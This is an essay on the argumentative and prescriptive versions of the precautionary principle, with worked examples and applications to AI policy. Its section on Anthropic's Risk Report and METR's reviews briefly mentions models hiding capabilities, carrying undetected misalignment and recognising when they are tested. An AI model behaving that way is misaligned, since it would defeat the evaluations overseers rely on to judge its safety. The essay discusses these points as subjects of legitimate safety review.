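# Argumentative and Prescriptive Versions of the Precautionary Principle, Applied to Advanced AI

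## The distinction between arguing and prescribing

The precautionary principle is a family of principles in environmental law, public health and technology policy. They share the idea that measures against a possible hazard may be warranted before science has established that the hazard exists. Regret over past delays partly motivated the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators discounted the danger of asbestos because it was unproven, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle goes back at least to West German environmental legislation of the 1970s, and governments have since written versions of it into agreements on the North Sea, climate change and genetically modified organisms. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, which examines the principle's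 use in governing artificial intelligence, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions. Some lawyers go further and derive from the principle a duty of states to regulate AI, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) do in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

Philosophers of risk sort definitions of the precautionary principle into two kinds. An argumentative version forbids citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing measures. A prescriptive version requires, recommends or permits a particular measure in response to a particular kind of uncertain threat. Two short texts, cited in almost every discussion of the principle, show the difference.

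### Rio and Wingspread

In June 1992, governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. SEHN published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some causal links lack full scientific proof. The statement also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than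 on the public.

Principle 15 governs the use of a reason for delay, whereas the Wingspread Statement governs whether measures are taken. Suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a river, and biologists suspect, without proof, that the solvent is killing the fish. An environment minister who postpones installing a filter "until the science is settled" breaches Principle 15. A minister who postpones it because a better filter will be on sale in the spring does not, and neither does one who shows that the same money would protect more fish in another river. Under the Wingspread Statement, all three ministers would have to justify the delay, because the solvent is still entering the river. An auditor would therefore need to read the minister's reasons to check compliance with Principle 15, but would look at what the minister did to check compliance with Wingspread.

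Neither text is purely argumentative or purely prescriptive. Principle 15 begins by commanding states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely and according to their capabilities. But its second sentence gives that approach its only content, a ban on using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so the case for calling the principle argumentative rests on that sentence. The Wingspread Statement calls for decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", which is in slight tension with its claim that precautionary measures "should be taken".

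### Where the terms come from

The terms "argumentative" and "prescriptive" come from *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002), a defence of the principle by five philosophers in Stockholm. Gail Charnley, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, had recently described the dispute between risk analysis and the principle as a skirmish in the old battle between science and ideology. Other critics called the principle absolutist, unscientific, a mere value judgement or a cause of new risks. The distinction appears in the reply to another charge, that the principle is ill-defined. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky had written in 1991 that it was too vague to serve as a regulatory standard.

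Sandin and colleagues largely concede that the precautionary principle is vague. They think it is a weak defence to say that rival rules, such as "only perform those risk reductions that are scientifically justified", are just as vague. That gives nobody a reason to prefer the precautionary principle, and the older rules have gathered court decisions and official guidance that partly make up for their loose wording. Their remedy is to write more exact versions of the principle, starting by separating those that govern argument from those that govern action.

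The order makes sense because the complaint that the principle never specifies how much evidence is enough, or which measures should follow, is about gaps in a rule for action. Principle 15 names no particular measure because it is, in their words, "a principle for what arguments are valid". They then set the argumentative kind aside as philosophically rather thin and spend the rest of the reply on what a prescriptive version has to specify.

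In a footnote, they credit the distinction to Julian Morris, who separated "weak" from "strong" versions in 2000, but they reject his labels because "the difference is one of kind rather than degree". A rule's severity is independent of whether it prescribes action, so a single scale from weak to strong cannot record both. For example, a rule that states shall adopt cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage would keep every limit in Principle 15. It would be much milder than Wingspread, but still prescriptive. If the ban on using uncertainty as an excuse instead had no limits, nobody could ever plead uncertainty about any threat, however small or costly to avert. That rule would be severe, but it would not direct anyone to do anything.

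In an example from the same paper, the European Chemical Industry Council (Cefic), a trade association, published a prescriptive version of the principle in a 1995 position paper and an argumentative version in a 1999 one. On a weak-to-strong scale the council had weakened its commitment, but it had also changed the kind of principle it endorsed, from a rule for action to a rule for debate. Sandin and colleagues do not explain the change. According to a news report from around that time, carried by IATP, the industry worried that European governments would misuse the principle to ban or restrict chemicals, and the council supported its use only after a proper risk assessment and with scientific evidence of the need for action. That fits the change of wording but does not prove the motive. An association can accept Principle 15 in full and still oppose every proposed ban, so long as it does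 so on grounds other than a lack of scientific certainty.

### What "weak" and "strong" hide

Morris's labels came into common use anyway, and they have caused confusion. In *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management of Modern Biotechnology*, the philosopher Marko Ahteensuu found four different tests for telling strong versions from weak ones. Depending on the writer, a strong version is one that requires no scientific evidence of the hazard, reverses the burden of proof, makes precaution mandatory or ignores costs. Two people can therefore agree that a rule is "weak" but disagree about what it implies.

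Morris's strong version of the principle, as Ahteensuu quotes it, is "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm". In his weak version, lack of certainty "is not a justification for preventing" a possibly harmful activity. Taken literally, the weak version reverses Rio's Principle 15, which stops a government from citing uncertainty to delay protection. Morris's wording would instead stop it from citing uncertainty to block the hazardous activity. This may be only a drafting slip, but a polluter could use it to argue against regulation.

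Later authors have merged the two pairs of labels. Munthe (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle*, contrasts a "prescriptive" or "strong" idea with a "weak" or "argumentative" one, and restates the argumentative idea as the claim that "acting on weak evidence may be acceptable" if the stakes look high. A regulator who accepts this permission may still decline to act solely because the evidence is uncertain. Rio's Principle 15 exists to exclude that reason. Excluding it is the only thing an argumentative version does, and Munthe's restatement omits it.

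Kaivanto may err in the opposite direction. His survey ranks the versions on "an ascending scale of stringency", with Rio as the definitive weak version and Wingspread above it as strong. But he reads the weak principle as one that "requires non-postponement of preventive intervention", and he builds on it a model of when a regulator should stop an AI product. The model weighs the expected cost of wrongly blocking an innovation against that of wrongly letting it spread. His reading has some merit. If a measure is cost-effective and uncertainty was the only reason for waiting, removing that reason leaves nothing to justify the wait. But Principle 15 does not establish that uncertainty was the only reason. Munthe's entry and Kaivanto's paper therefore both apply "weak" to a rule that is neither a permission, as Munthe reads it, nor a requirement, as Kaivanto does.

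The idea of a single scale nonetheless has wide appeal. The essay *Precautions & nature* places the versions on a continuum, from weak ones "to which no reasonable person could object" to strong ones that would overturn regulatory policy. This scale roughly shows how much each version would disrupt existing practice, but it is a poor guide to what a given clause obliges anyone to do.

### Barring, permitting and requiring

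It is more useful to ask whether a legal text bars an excuse, permits a measure or requires one. Principle 15 bars an excuse, because the governments at Rio agreed not to use uncertainty as a reason for delay. The clearest example of a permission is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seed. Under its Article 10, which Ahteensuu quotes, lack of scientific certainty about an organism's harmful effects "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate" on its import. Both provisions begin with a lack of certainty and continue with "shall not", but the Cartagena clause leaves the importing country free to refuse the seed or let it in.

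Wingspread goes on to require measures. Permission and requirement are both prescriptive, since both concern what someone does about a threat, but they differ in force. Sandin and colleagues hold that any prescriptive version has to specify its force, and give "mandatory" and "merely permitted" as possible options. The declaration of the 1987 North Sea conference falls between these two. In it, governments accepted that a precautionary approach "may require action" against the most dangerous substances before there was clear proof of a causal link, without specifying when it would. Kaivanto points out that "should", the verb Wingspread uses, can express either a duty or merely what would be desirable.

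The French economist Olivier Godard's well-known 1997 definition shows how easily the rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay can be overlooked. In the weak version, restricting a potentially dangerous activity before the danger is certain can be justified; in the strong version, it is imperative. Both versions are prescriptive, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration fits neither. Ahteensuu notes that Principle 15 prevents uncertainty from being a reason to postpone precautions but does not make it a justification for taking them. Yet he classifies the principle as "a slighter version of the weak interpretation", which puts it back on the weak-to-strong scale that his paper criticises.

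The three kinds of clause give different people grounds for complaint. If a rule requires measures, residents downstream of the factory can object that the ministry has done nothing. A rule that only permits measures gives them no such grounds and mainly protects the ministry when the factory's owner objects to being regulated on suspicion. It also causes a problem in trade law, because it may be hard to show whether a country is using its discretion for safety or to protect its farmers from imports. If a rule bars excuses, the residents can object to the ministry's explanation, and the ministry can answer with a better one.

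### What makes an action precautionary

Prescriptive versions call for precautionary measures, so it helps to know what those are. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, gives a definition with three conditions. An action is precautionary with respect to some undesirable outcome if and only if:

1. the agent performs it with the intention of preventing that outcome;
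2. the agent does not believe that, without the action, the outcome is certain or highly probable;
3. the agent has good reasons, by some standard outside his or her own head, for thinking that the outcome might occur, that the action will help to prevent it, and that the outcome is not already certain or highly probable.

Each condition rules out some actions. A man who brings a fire extinguisher to a fancy dress party as part of his costume has not taken a precaution, even if the extinguisher later puts out a fire, because he didn't bring it to guard against fire. A parachute is a precaution for an aerobatics pilot who expects to land normally, but not for someone who jumps from a plane at 13,000 feet, because death without it is close to certain. A worker who dances at the factory gates each morning to appease the spirits in a toxic chemical fails the third condition, even if he sincerely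 believes the dance works.

The definition separates precaution from prevention. To prevent something is to bring it about that it does not happen, which needs no intention, so a bush can prevent a fall from a cliff. Precaution requires intention but not success. A householder who buys and maintains a good fire extinguisher has taken a precaution even if the extinguisher jams and the house burns down. Precaution also differs from pessimism, which concerns beliefs. Sandin imagines two pilots, Harry and Sally, who are equally and highly confident that they will not crash. Only Sally buys a parachute, so she has taken a precaution without being more pessimistic than Harry.

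This helps clarify real disputes. When the United States attacked the European ban on growth hormones in beef as lacking a scientific basis, it was in effect denying part of the third condition, that there were good reasons to think the harm might occur. Critics of the controls on TBT, a toxic ship paint, argued instead that the controls were not precautionary, because regulators had acted only after the ecological damage was extensively documented.

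The definition fits prescriptive versions well but argumentative ones so poorly that Sandin doubts whether refusing a bad argument counts as precaution at all. Later surveys classify the argumentative version differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, divides precautionary principles into action-guiding ones for selecting a course of action, epistemic ones about what to believe under uncertainty, and procedural ones about how to reach a decision. It places the argumentative version among the procedural principles, treating it as a rule about which arguments may be considered in making the decision.

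Sandin illustrates precautionary reasoning with genetically modified crops: we do not know whether they are environmentally safe, and for that reason we should prohibit them. He notes that a critic can dispute either the ignorance or the "should". Writers on AI policy do not seem to have adopted the terms argumentative and prescriptive, but the illustration also works with the sentence "we do not know that this model is safe". Suppose a developer wants to postpone safety tests because nobody has proved its new model dangerous. Someone who replies with that sentence is using it argumentatively, to rebut the developer's reason, and leaves open whether these particular tests are worth doing. A regulator who says the same words and adds "so you may not release it" is using them as a premise for a prescription. The prohibition follows only if there is also a rule that specifies the harm and requires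 withholding the model under that degree of uncertainty.

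## What the argumentative version rules out

The argumentative version of the precautionary principle is aimed at one argument for delay:

1. Nobody has established that the activity is harmful.
2. A harm that nobody has established gives no reason to act.
3. So there is no reason to act yet, and the sensible course is to wait.

Anyone who invokes Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration grants that the harm is unproven, because the principle only matters while scientists are unsure, but claims that an unproven harm can still be a reason to act. If so, the lack of proof alone does not justify waiting, but it does not follow that the measure is justified. The reason to act may be strong, or so weak that the cost of the measure outweighs it.

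Druzin and colleagues argue that, given what is at stake with AI, "the absence of scientific certainty cannot justify regulatory inaction", and that states therefore have an obligation to address the threat. The first claim is the argumentative version, and the second does not follow from it. The obligation has to be justified by their other grounds, including the right to life in human rights law.

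### Arguments from ignorance

Sandin and colleagues think the argumentative version "says little more than that arguments from ignorance should not be used". An argument from ignorance infers that something is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Philosophers generally consider such arguments trivially fallacious, so a rule against them requires little of anyone.

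The argument for delay closely resembles the textbook fallacy, but it ends in a decision rather than a belief. Someone who commits the fallacy concludes, for example, that a solvent is harmless because nobody has shown otherwise. A minister can argue for delay while privately suspecting that the solvent kills fish, by giving that suspicion no weight until someone confirms it. This may be why people who would never commit the fallacy in an academic discussion still argue for delay when they make policy.

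Some arguments from a lack of evidence are good ones. Sandin and colleagues cite in passing the philosopher Douglas Walton's 1992 article "Nonfallacious arguments from ignorance". A failed search is evidence of absence if the search would probably have found the thing. Suppose biologists put the chance that the solvent is killing fish at 20 per cent, and then run a survey that never raises a false alarm and finds nothing. If the survey had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the probability of harm falls to about 2 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 18 per cent, and the biologists have learned almost nothing. Principle 15 does not prevent a minister from citing the first result as evidence of safety, but a minister who relied on the second would still be arguing from ignorance.

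Inferring danger from a lack of proof of safety is as fallacious as inferring safety from a lack of proof of danger, but Principle 15 restricts only reasons for postponing protection. Logic alone cannot explain this asymmetry, and the usual explanation is historical. In his review of a book by the philosopher of science Daniel Steel, Boyer (2019) summarises Steel's case that costly delays in environmental policy have been common and that rushes into harmful, unnecessary regulation have been relatively rare.

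### Steel's reply to the charge of triviality

Critics say that a weak version of the precautionary principle is true but trivial, since no reasonable person would insist on complete certainty before taking precautions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel replies that the weak version has content because it restricts which decision rules governments should use. He calls it the Meta-Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, governments should not treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious threat to the environment, so they should avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The principle is "meta" because it constrains how a regulator chooses a method for setting a cap on arsenic in drinking water, for example, but does not determine whether the cap should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

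The method Steel has in mind is cost-benefit analysis used on its own. According to Steel, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, cost-benefit analysis warrants a precaution "only if it can be shown" that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion if the threat is real. Its expected benefits exceed its cost if the probability of the threat is above 1 per cent. If scientists can only place that probability between 0.1 and 10 per cent, nobody can show that the benefits exceed the cost, so the measure fails because of uncertainty, even though no official has cited uncertainty as a reason to reject it.

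Applying the rule to procedures as well as arguments answers the charge that nobody reasonable needs it. Reasonable people may never openly demand certainty, yet still work under a procedure that requires something close to it. This is also a fair extension of Principle 15, since it would be odd to forbid an excuse in debate and then build it into the forms officials fill in.

Steel's rule counts against demanding demonstrated probabilities but leaves the practice of weighing costs and benefits mostly intact. An analyst who is willing to use a best guess of, say, 3 per cent can run the same cost-benefit analysis and recommend the measure. Steel's broad notion of uncertainty widens the rule's scope somewhat. As Boyer reports it, scientific uncertainty is the lack of a model whose predictions are empirically well confirmed for the task at hand, so a precise figure from an untested model doesn't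 remove the uncertainty.

Steel's criterion also gives little basis for choosing among the rules that survive it. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, works without any probabilities. So does minimax regret, which picks the option that could fall least far short of the best available result, and Steel notes that the two can easily conflict. Even "never regulate anything" passes if the only requirement is that uncertainty should not paralyse the rule, because someone who follows it refuses to act whatever the evidence and so never needs uncertainty as an excuse. The philosopher Colin Klein, who follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about norms, expects laws based on it to be less fine-grained than people would hope. Little of this would trouble Steel, because the Meta-Precautionary Principle is only one part of his account. By itself, it does constrain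 procedure, but two regulators who both obey it can still do opposite things.

### Evidence for action and evidence for proof

Sandin and colleagues show that people make an unstated value judgement when they claim that an unproven harm gives no reason to act because policy should follow science. Anyone who makes this claim assumes that action requires as much evidence as scientific proof does. Supporters of precaution hold that less evidence is enough for action. Both positions concern what people ought to do, so no experiment could decide between them.

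The two standards serve different purposes. A scientist can err by finding an effect that does not exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative). Scientists doing pure research treat false positives as the worse error, because later work builds on accepted results. For a regulator, treating a highly toxic substance as harmless may be much worse than restricting a harmless one. Sandin and colleagues say that scientific standards of proof largely reflect economy in research, and that it would be "a strange coincidence" if they always matched what practical action requires. They also quote the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be.

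A little algebra makes the point sharper. Let *F* be the cost of an unnecessary measure, *M* the cost of a missed harm that the measure would have averted, and *p* the probability that the harm is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability of harm if an unnecessary measure and a missed harm are equally bad, and 1 per cent if the missed harm is 99 times as bad. A regulator who waits until the harm is 95 per cent probable acts as if an unnecessary measure were 19 times as bad as a missed harm. Few people would defend that ratio for a poisoned river, let alone for a catastrophe.

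The 95 per cent here is not quite the same as the 5 per cent significance level, which limits how often a test will report an effect when none exists. But the significance level has the same defect as a guide to policy. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) object that it is fixed and does not respond to the consequences of error, which are the main concern in policy. They then model the precautionary principle as the extreme case, in which the decision-maker intervenes whatever the signal. That goes well beyond the argumentative version, which leaves open where the threshold for action should be and requires only that it not automatically be the threshold for proof.

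### Rules about belief

The versions of the principle discussed so far affect how people use their beliefs, but not which beliefs they hold. An epistemic version would require decision-makers to form or accept beliefs in a way that protects against harm. Martin Peterson, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, later defended such a version in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007). He recommends against using the principle as a decision rule in medicine, based on an impossibility theorem he had published earlier, and argues that it should guide beliefs instead.

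He grounds the epistemic version in three principles. The first is a preference for false positives over false negatives. The second, the principle of non-monotonicity, is that more is not always better. The third, the ecumenical principle, is that a precautionary appraisal must consider all expert views, including those of experts who are not prominent or influential.

Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, finds that Peterson's own rules for applying the ecumenical principle undermine it. Under those rules, a decision-maker must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if at least some do, and must not believe it if none do. If the famous experts think a treatment works and a few obscure ones think it does not, the rules permit the decision-maker to side with the famous experts and ignore the others, which is what the ecumenical principle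 was meant to prevent.

Elkin's remedy is for the decision-maker to keep the experts' conflicting probabilities together as a set, called an imprecise probability. If two equally reliable doctors put the chance that a treatment works at 0.3 and 0.9, the average of 0.6 hides their disagreement and makes the treatment look better supported than it is. Keeping both numbers is clearly better than picking a side, but every expert's opinion goes into the set unweighted. One eccentric can therefore stretch the set from near zero to near one, so much depends on who counts as an expert. Elkin also suggests two possible decision rules but otherwise leaves open how to act on such a set.

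The epistemic version fits badly with what Peterson and his co-authors wrote in 2002. They defended the principle against the charge of being unscientific by arguing that a precautionary decision-maker uses the same evidence as anyone else, gives it "the same relative weights", and differs only in needing less of it to justify action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peterson's later view is that decision-makers should care more about whether their beliefs are likely to protect human health than whether they are likely to be true. Other epistemic versions explicitly give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, which a regulator cannot do while also weighing evidence as everyone else does.

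Two regulators both ban an additive. Harriet thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it causes cancer and considers that enough to justify a ban. George has trained himself to believe that it does cause cancer. The difference affects their next decision, when a manufacturer proposes a substitute with a 20 per cent chance of causing cancer. Harriet can see that the substitute is worse, but George would consider almost any substitute an improvement because he believes the original causes cancer.

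This is one form of a wider objection, which the encyclopedia attributes to Harris and Holm, that systematically discounting evidence on one side distorts beliefs in the long run and may do more harm than good. Defenders reply that regulatory science aims to reduce harm, whereas ordinary science aims at truth, and that Peterson's principles are addressed only to decision-makers. This reply answers the objection for scientific journals but not for George. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Steel, who wants precaution in both the science and the decision, risks double counting. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, and the regulator has set the threshold for action at 1 per cent because a missed harm would be so costly. If the scientists report 2 per cent because of the same worry, the measure goes ahead only because both they and the regulator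 have adjusted for it.

Toxicologists avoid most of this by dividing a dose that animals tolerate by a safety factor, usually 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. The factor is an openly cautious assumption that they use until they have better data. They don't have to believe that humans are 100 times as sensitive as rats, so their beliefs can still follow the evidence. The 2002 position is sounder for the same reason, since it lets a regulator be as cautious as the stakes warrant without being misinformed.

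### Three cases from AI policy

Three recent cases show what the argumentative version does and does not exclude in debates about AI: the dispute over a California bill, an essay against early regulation, and a developer's report on the risks of its own models. The classifications below are interpretations.

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In a March 2024 letter opposing the bill, Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote that it forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats" for which there was "no basis in reality". If this means that legislators should not act on the threats because nobody has demonstrated them, the argumentative version rules the argument out. It could instead mean that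 the threats are known to be unreal, which would be a legitimate reason to oppose the bill but would need evidence, and the letter offers none.

The argumentative version does not rule out the rest of the letter. Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill regulated developers when it should have addressed misuse, favoured established models over those of new entrants, and made developers answer for changes other people made to their models. It also objected that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it, when they could not yet know its capabilities. This last objection does appeal to uncertainty, but as a reason why the measure could not work, so someone convinced that the threat was real could still make it.

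A later attack on the bill, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (August 2024), contrasted "theoretical threats" with "real-life consequences" for California's technology economy. But the bill was not in force, so its economic consequences were also forecasts, and the coalition asked for proof only of the threats.

Representative Zoe Lofgren's letter on the bill, which the House Science Committee Democrats published that month, is harder to classify. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist. The argumentative version allows this as an objection to those particular requirements. The objection would be much weaker against a different measure, such as funding development of the missing evaluations. But Lofgren also said that she supported governance against "demonstrable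 risks to public safety". If that excludes every risk not yet demonstrated, it brings back the standard of proof that Principle 15 was written to remove.

The argumentative version permits the case against early regulation in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by the pseudonymous engineer prof serious. The essay warns against "regulating for speculative harms" and argues that governments should respond to evidence of harm. This resembles the excluded argument, but the reasons given concern the drawbacks of acting too soon. Early rules can become embedded in technical infrastructure and outlast their justification, protect incumbents, and give false comfort. They can also restrict the experiments needed to understand the risk, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. The essay also calls for action under uncertainty, in the form of an observatory that collects data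 on incidents and near misses and has a direct route to bodies that can intervene quickly.

The essay passes this test but could still be wrong. Its point about experiments counts against a ban, but much less against a rule that requires developers to run tests and publish the results. An observatory is useful only against harms that give some warning and leave time to respond. Whether the worst harms from AI would do so is a factual question that the argumentative version does not address.

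Reviewers can conclude that a risk is low without arguing from ignorance, as an outside review of one developer's risk report shows. In August, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment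 training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

These two findings are consistent. The strength of the claim "We have found no serious misalignment" depends on how good the search was, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, which would make a clean result resemble the bad survey of the river. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on a different claim, supported by separate evidence, that the models could not do catastrophic damage even if they were misaligned. They also avoided the opposite fallacy of concluding from the gaps in the report that the models were misaligned.

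Reassurance of this kind becomes outdated as models become more capable. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The argumentative version would rule out a developer's reply that nothing needed to change because nobody had proved the models had crossed the threshold. The developer could still argue that the risk was low even if they had, and METR would agree.

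## What the prescriptive version requires, and whether it is coherent

A prescriptive version of the precautionary principle must specify what a regulator should do about an uncertain threat, so it needs much more content than the argumentative version, which only rules out one excuse. Sandin and colleagues express the common structure as an if-then template with four parts: when a threat exists (1) and is uncertain (2), a certain kind of action (3) is required (4). The Wingspread Statement fits this template but leaves most of the parts unspecified. Before anyone can apply such a rule, its drafters must specify the types of hazard it covers, the level of evidence that triggers it, the types of measure it calls for, and how strongly it calls for them.

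A hypothetical law shows why all four matter. It covers AI models that could help someone cause a pandemic. If independent testers find that such a model gives novices substantial help with the laboratory work, the developer must withhold it until new tests show that the problem is fixed. Without the limit on hazards, the law would also cover a model that gives bad tax advice. If mere suspicion were enough evidence, a competitor could block a release by claiming to suspect a danger. If the law required only "measures", a warning label would be enough, and if "must" became "may", the regulator would not have to act on the test results.

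A rule should also require less evidence for a worse harm. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, object that people disagree about how bad a harm is. A construction company and an environmental regulator will rate the loss of a salmon species very differently, so the rule needs some way to settle whose rating counts. Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that every rule that weighs harms has this problem and that ordinary politics deals with it. That seems right, though legislators would have to settle the matter before writing the evidence requirement.

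### Absolutism and the de minimis threshold

Critics call the principle absolutist because they think it forces decision-makers to act on extremely unlikely harms. Sandin and colleagues illustrate the charge with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, which carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10¹⁹ over a 70-year life. Cancer is a serious harm and food without the colouring would look almost as tasty, so the principle seems to require a ban. But if all eight billion people ate the colouring throughout their lives, the chance of even one extra cancer case would be below one in a billion. Taken to the extreme, the principle would forbid everything, because both taking tomorrow off and going to work might conceivably start a world war.

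Sandin and colleagues reply that a rule can require evidence without requiring full proof. They found no authoritative text that required precautions without any particular evidence of a hazard. A rule can also specify the level of evidence needed. Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation". This reply answers the world-war example, where there is no evidence at all, but not the food colouring example, because scientists could have excellent evidence that a risk exists but is tiny.

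For such cases they suggest a de minimis threshold, a probability below which decision-makers ignore a possible harm. The US Food and Drug Administration used the idea to justify not enforcing a law that banned all carcinogenic food additives, even weak carcinogens. Supporters of precaution can adopt a threshold without contradicting themselves, although they will presumably set it lower than other people would. They need to know only whether the probability is below the threshold, which is less than an expected-value calculation requires.

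Carter and Peterson doubt that this works when the probability estimate is itself uncertain. Suppose a toxicologist puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion but is only 1 per cent confident in that estimate. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the less she trusts her estimate, the safer the substance looks. Separate thresholds for risk and confidence avoid this problem, but then a tiny drop in confidence can outweigh a huge drop in risk. Steglich-Petersen would instead calculate the probability that the substance is safe, because the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the substance. Low confidence then makes the substance look less safe, as it should. Carter and Peterson reply that a burden of proof determines who must supply information but not how to combine it.

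They are right about the burden of proof, but multiplication is a poor way to combine the numbers in either direction. The overall risk also depends on how dangerous the substance is if the estimate is wrong. If we have 1 per cent confidence in the estimate, and the chance of cancer would be one in a thousand if it were wrong, the overall chance is also about one in a thousand. Multiplying that 1 per cent by near-certain safety overstates the danger, since it makes the substance almost certainly dangerous. The main difficulty is that often nobody knows how large the risk would be if the estimate were wrong. A developer who puts the risk from a model at one in a million should therefore also ask how large the risk would be if the analysis behind that figure were mistaken.

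### Maximin and a rival developer

A threshold determines which threats count, but the regulator still has to choose between options. Writers on the principle have often used maximin for this, since it needs only a ranking of outcomes, not probabilities. The following example uses stipulated values to show how the rules work.

| | Model is benign | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | +10 | −1000 |
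| Delay | +8 | −400 |

Delay gives up a little if the model is benign and limits the damage if it is dangerous, perhaps because defences improve in the meantime. Under maximin, delay is better because its worst outcome is −400 rather than −1000, and this would hold even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. Expected value depends on the probability of danger, *p*. Training now is worth 10 − 1010*p* and delaying is worth 8 − 408*p*, so delay is better only if *p* is above 2/602, or about 0.33 per cent. For anyone who puts *p* at even 1 per cent, both rules likely favour delay. They conflict only at very small probabilities, and a de minimis threshold would remove much of that conflict.

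Now add a third possibility, in which the developer's own model is benign but delay allows a less careful rival to cause the catastrophe.

| | Model is benign | Model is dangerous | Rival causes catastrophe if developer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | +10 | −1000 | +10 |
| Delay | +8 | −400 | −1000 |

Both options now have a worst case of −1000, so maximin gives no answer. A common tie-breaker is to compare the second-worst outcomes, and this would favour training now (+10 against −400). Expected value still gives an answer, but it depends on the rival. If the third column has a probability of 1 per cent, delay is better only if the chance that the developer's own model is dangerous is above about 2 per cent.

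The example illustrates the risk trade-off charge that precautions against one danger create or enlarge others. In a case Sandin and colleagues discuss, giving up pesticides may protect the environment but raise the risk of crop failure and famine, and a substitute less toxic to nerves may cause cancer. Precautions can also do harm indirectly by making people poorer, because wealth and health are strongly correlated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, and so paralyses anyone who follows it.

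Sandin and colleagues reply that the framing is too narrow, and that any decision rule gives misleading results when the framing is too narrow. The tables support this. If the chance of danger is 1 per cent, delay has the higher expected value in the first table, but training now has the higher expected value in the second if the rival column is also 1 per cent likely. Sandin and colleagues concede that the principle may tempt people to focus on one conspicuous threat, so they say it should also apply to the precautionary measures it prescribes. Steel later included a similar consistency requirement in his own version.

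This reply shows that the principle isn't the source of the error, but once the error is corrected, the principle may not favor either option. When the developer applies maximin to delay as well as to training, it finds a possible catastrophe on each side. The encyclopedia cites Alan Randall's answer to Sunstein, that the harms of action and inaction are not typically in balance. That is plausible for a chemical with a safe substitute. With AI, people disagree about whether restraint by a careful developer would give the lead to a careless one, and maximin cannot use evidence about how likely this is. But a rule that also bound the rival would remove the third column, and maximin would again favor delay.

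### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin for every choice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the encyclopedia lists:

1. the likelihoods of the outcomes are unknown or at best extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
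4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

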